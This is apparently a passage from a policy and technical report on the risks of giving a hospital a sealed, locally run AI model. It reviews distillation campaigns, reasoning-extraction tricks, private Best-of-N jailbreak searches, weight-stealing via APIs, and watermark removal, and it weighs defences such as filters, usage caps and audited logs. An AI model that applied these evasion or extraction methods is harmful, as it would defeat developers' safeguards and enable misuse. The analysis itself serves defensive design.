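Slow changes to a filter matter because attackers adapt quickly. During its campaign, MiniMax, one of the three companies, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A hospital that took two weeks to review a new image would run the old filter for those two weeks unless the developer stopped the model. Cheng and colleagues count it as a benefit that an owner can't alter a downloaded copy, because users know exactly what they have, but this is a drawback for a safety filter.

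Sealing makes fake customers more expensive to set up. Anthropic found one proxy network, a service that resells access to AI models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing any that Anthropic banned. A front company would need a contract and a GPU server for each sealed copy, though it might need only one copy.

### What can stay inside the approved software

A filter that checks requests and answers can run in the CVM beside the model, as part of the measured code. The same software can cap usage and write encrypted logs.

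It also controls what the hospital gets back. According to Zhou and colleagues, an interface can reveal text, the probabilities of the most likely tokens, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and response times. Staff who read summaries need only the text, so the developer can leave out the probabilities and embeddings.

The model's reasoning also needs protection. Many models write out their thinking before they answer. Anthropic calls these transcripts the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Claude's API returns an encrypted reference to the reasoning instead of the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full transcripts.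 Sealed software could avoid this by keeping the reasoning in protected memory and deleting it after each answer.

That wouldn't stop a recipient from asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba did this by adding a fixed instruction to every request. A filter can look for such instructions, but the hospital may have a good reason to ask why a summary mentions one diagnosis and omits another.

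Fine-tuning lets the hospital change the model's behaviour without seeing its weights. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that tampered with models through developers' own fine-tuning APIs, and they warn that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards. The developer could forbid fine-tuning, or have the software run a fixed set of safety tests after each round and serve the model only if it passes. The tests would miss any harmful behaviour they didn't cover.

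The developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, which needs no monitoring afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies, but that one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They think filtering works better for whole technical fields than for habits such as refusing harmful requests.

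### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. Before writing each token, the teacher gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The student reads the same preceding text and gives its own probabilities. Training then adjusts the student's weights to shrink the difference, which researchers usually measure as

L = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

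Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the text so far is "The chest pain is probably", and the teacher gives "cardiac" 60%, "muscular" 30% and "gastric" 10%. The student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, so L is about 0.09. Training will raise the student's probability for "cardiac" and lower the other two.

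A student model that sees only the teacher's text gets one word, perhaps "cardiac". Training on −log q(cardiac) raises the student's probability for "cardiac" but doesn't show whether the teacher gave "muscular" a similar probability or almost none. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, the frequencies of its words would approach its probabilities. But the student would need around 230 samples to estimate a 30% probability to within about three percentage points, while a single list of the teacher's probabilities would give the exact figure. Real vocabularies are also much larger than the one in this example. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 151,936 tokens.

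As a compromise, a developer might return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) tests this kind of limit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, then trained student models from it and measured how much of the 40.6-point gain each student acquired. The paper reports that, under the limit, how closely a student matches the teacher's probabilities doesn't reliably show how much of the teacher's ability it has acquired. A developer therefore has to train a student and test it on the task, rather than assume that hiding most of the probabilities protects the ability.

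### The final layer of a production model

Detailed output probabilities once revealed some of a model's actual weights. At the end of each step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers, its hidden vector, by a final weight matrix to get one score per token. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Similarly, two numbers are enough to locate any point on a flat sheet, even if its position is recorded with three coordinates.

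In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used API queries to find the length of a model's hidden vector and then its final-layer matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. They recovered the final layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs.

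The attack recovered only one layer, which is useless without the others. It relied on token probabilities and a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. A sealed model that offered both would be easier to attack than those APIs were, because the recipient would pay nothing per query and nobody would notice the unusual requests.

### How much one server could produce

Suppose the hospital's server generates 5,000 output tokens per second across all requests. Yin and Wang measured speeds not far below that on a B300 server in confidential mode, although a very large model could be slower. At that rate, the server would produce 432 million tokens a day.

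The table compares this with the distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported. Anthropic counts exchanges (a request and its answer), not tokens, so the last column assumes 1,000 output tokens per exchange. If the real average were 2,000, the times would double.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Time for one server to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 8 hours |
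| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 8 days |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | 30 days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 22 hours |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 8 days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 28 days |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 53 days |
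| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 350 days |

One private server could therefore match most of these campaigns within two months without using fake accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and matching that rate would take seven such servers.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents them as allegations and says Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The counts also depend on the period covered. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges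 between 22 April and 5 June. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest answers.

The exchange counts don't show how much the campaigns improved the companies' models. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it doesn't give the number.

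A recipient can also profit from a sealed model without training anything, by selling its conversation logs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations with AI models, and Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought some for distillation. Even if a hospital is honest, one of its administrators could sell its logs, including the patient records in them.

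### What a student fails to copy

A student doesn't inherit everything. *Beyond Imitation* tested three student models of different sizes on 1,000 worked solutions that an automatic checker had confirmed. The researchers cut each solution off a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had each student finish it four times from each point. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the share of endings that reached the right answer:

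| Student's size | All solutions | "Fragile" half | "Robust" half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 71% | 48% | 94% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 85% | 73% | 98% |
| 4 billion weights | 92% | 85% | 99% |

The researchers chose the fragile half because the smallest student tended to fail on those problems, so the selection partly explains its 48%. The larger students finished many of the same solutions correctly, which is the more useful finding. A rival developer would probably train a much larger student than any of these and could expect to lose less. Finishing a solution is also easier than finding one, so the figures may overstate the ability of all three students.

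Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model either. It also says that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning transfers between fields. If that is right, a hospital model whose filter blocks every question about weapons could still help someone train an unfiltered model that answers them.

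### Searching for jailbreaks in private

If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 0.01% chance of working, 10,000 attempts would succeed 63% of the time and 50,000 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the chance of success still grows with their number. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) reports that up to 10,000 automated attempts per harmful request succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

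Those models are now old, and developers have added stronger filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that one such filter cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. A sealed model could include such a filter. But 4.4% of 10,000 is 440 successes, and someone searching in private needs only one that works for their purpose.

The hospital's server could make the 10,000 attempts in under seven minutes, at 200 tokens per answer. On an API, each failure also risks a ban. If that risk were 1 in 1,000, the attacker would lose about ten accounts, which would make the search slower and more expensive but not impossible. The developer's staff could also study the failed attempts made on an API, but they would not see those made on a sealed model.

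Anthropic describes a search of this kind on its own service. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A recipient of a sealed model could test techniques on its own hardware and use the developer's hosted service only after finding one that worked.

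Whether a jailbreak found on a sealed copy would also work on the developer's hosted service depends on how similar the two systems are. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) developed attacks on open models and tried them on closed ones. The attacks worked 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% of the time on Claude 2. A sealed copy of the hosted model would be a much better practice target than an unrelated open model. The developer could make transfer less likely by running different filters on its hosted service, although a jailbreak that exploited the weights themselves might still get past both sets of filters.

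### Testing the defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers take through the company's API by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says this figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic made the measurement itself and that attackers may have moved to other providers.

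Only part of that defence could go into a sealed model. The two-stage classifier that detects extraction attempts could run in the CVM, but The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also made it harder to probe the protected reasoning repeatedly through proxy networks, and KultureGeek reports that it sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. The recipient of a sealed model can probe the classifier as often as the software allows, so the 90 to 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work alone.

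Among defences that need no outside monitoring, usage limits are the strongest against distillation. Suppose the hospital writes 2,000 summaries a day of 500 tokens each, or 1 million tokens. A cap of 5 million tokens a day would leave room for busy days, and collecting MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would take about seven years instead of 30 days. Twenty recipients working together could still collect that many in just over four months.

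The daily cap should cover requests as well as tokens. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produced scores for training a student model by reinforcement learning (training by reward). A grade might take ten tokens, so a cap of 5 million tokens a day would allow 500,000 grades. A second cap of 10,000 requests a day would prevent this. Anthropic now charges for some blocked requests, and sealed software could similarly count each blocked request as 50 requests against the daily limit. All these counters need protection against rollback.

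Request caps do much less against jailbreaks. A limit of 10,000 requests a day extends a seven-minute search for a jailbreak to a day, or longer if blocked requests count more toward the limit.

A watermark can help the developer detect misuse after it happens. As the model writes, the software uses a secret key to favour certain tokens slightly, and anyone with the key can later detect the pattern in a long enough text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up detectable traces, even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. If each hospital's copy had its own key, the developer could test a rival's model for these traces and find out which hospital's copy had produced the answers used to train it.

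However, a careful recipient can remove the watermark traces from a student model trained on the sealed model's answers. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that eliminated them: paraphrasing the answers before training, and correcting the student's outputs afterwards. The second method also preserved what the student had learned. Watermarking may therefore detect copying by careless recipients but not by the most capable ones.

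*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a different defence, which changes how the model makes its random choices, and tests it on image and language models. This defence is too new to rely on. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services at less than half the rate they test attacks.

Delayed review of encrypted logs would give the developer some of the evidence it has on an API. The software could link each log entry to the previous one and send a short fingerprint of the latest entry with every renewal request, so the developer would notice if the hospital deleted or replaced part of the log. Log review works best with a token cap. Without one, the server would have produced 13 billion tokens before a monthly review began, about as many as MiniMax's whole campaign under the same assumption. With the 5-million-token cap, the recipient would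 have at most 150 million, equal to the smallest campaign in the table. The review would come too late to stop a jailbreak, but it could show the developer what to fix in its hosted service.

### The hospital wanted nobody to read its records

The logs would contain patient records, and the hospital ran the model locally to keep those records from outsiders. Anthropic's report on misuse shows how much a developer can learn from monitoring. It describes surveillance video from Chengdu, internal plans from a Chinese technology company and live credentials for a Russian government database. According to Anthropic, this material was in user requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded to Claude, probably without telling the users. A hospital could conclude from the report that monitoring catches serious abuse and still not want its own use monitored.

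Sending only flagged conversations to reviewers would reduce the exposure. Anthropic reports that its distillation safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1% of requests. At a rate of 0.1%, the hospital's 2,000 daily requests would produce two false alarms a day, and reviewers would read about 60 patients' notes each month as a result.

The software could instead send statistics with no text, such as the number of requests, the share that the filter blocked and a score for how repetitive they were. If the hospital could read the report before forwarding it, it could confirm that the report contained no patient data, and a signature from the CVM would stop the hospital from altering the numbers. But a distiller could read the report too, and would vary its prompts until the repetition score looked normal. Encrypting the report would hide the score from the distiller, but an honest hospital would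 then have to trust that the report contained only statistics.

Cheng and colleagues' permission tokens have a similar weakness if the developer sees only a hash of each request. Rewording a prompt changes the hash completely, so the developer can't tell that thousands of requests are versions of the same question.

An outside auditor whom both sides accept is probably the best compromise for a hospital. The auditor could hold the key to the logs, read only flagged conversations on the hospital's premises, and tell the developer whether it had found distillation or misuse, without revealing patient details. This would let one more person see some records, which the hospital's privacy rules might not allow. An intelligence agency or defence ministry would be much less likely to agree.

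For models with advanced biological abilities, Anthropic argues that filters aren't enough. Its report describes researchers with links to state programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or to weapons. The classifier let most of it through by design, because it targets known weapons and can't determine a specialist's intentions. Anthropic concludes that to provide such abilities safely, a developer must also check who the user is and keep enough data to spot misuse. A developer can check a hospital's identity before shipping a sealed model, but it can keep data only if the hospital agrees. If the hospital refuses, a developer that accepts Anthropic's argument would have to remove those abilities from the sealed version or keep the model on its own servers.
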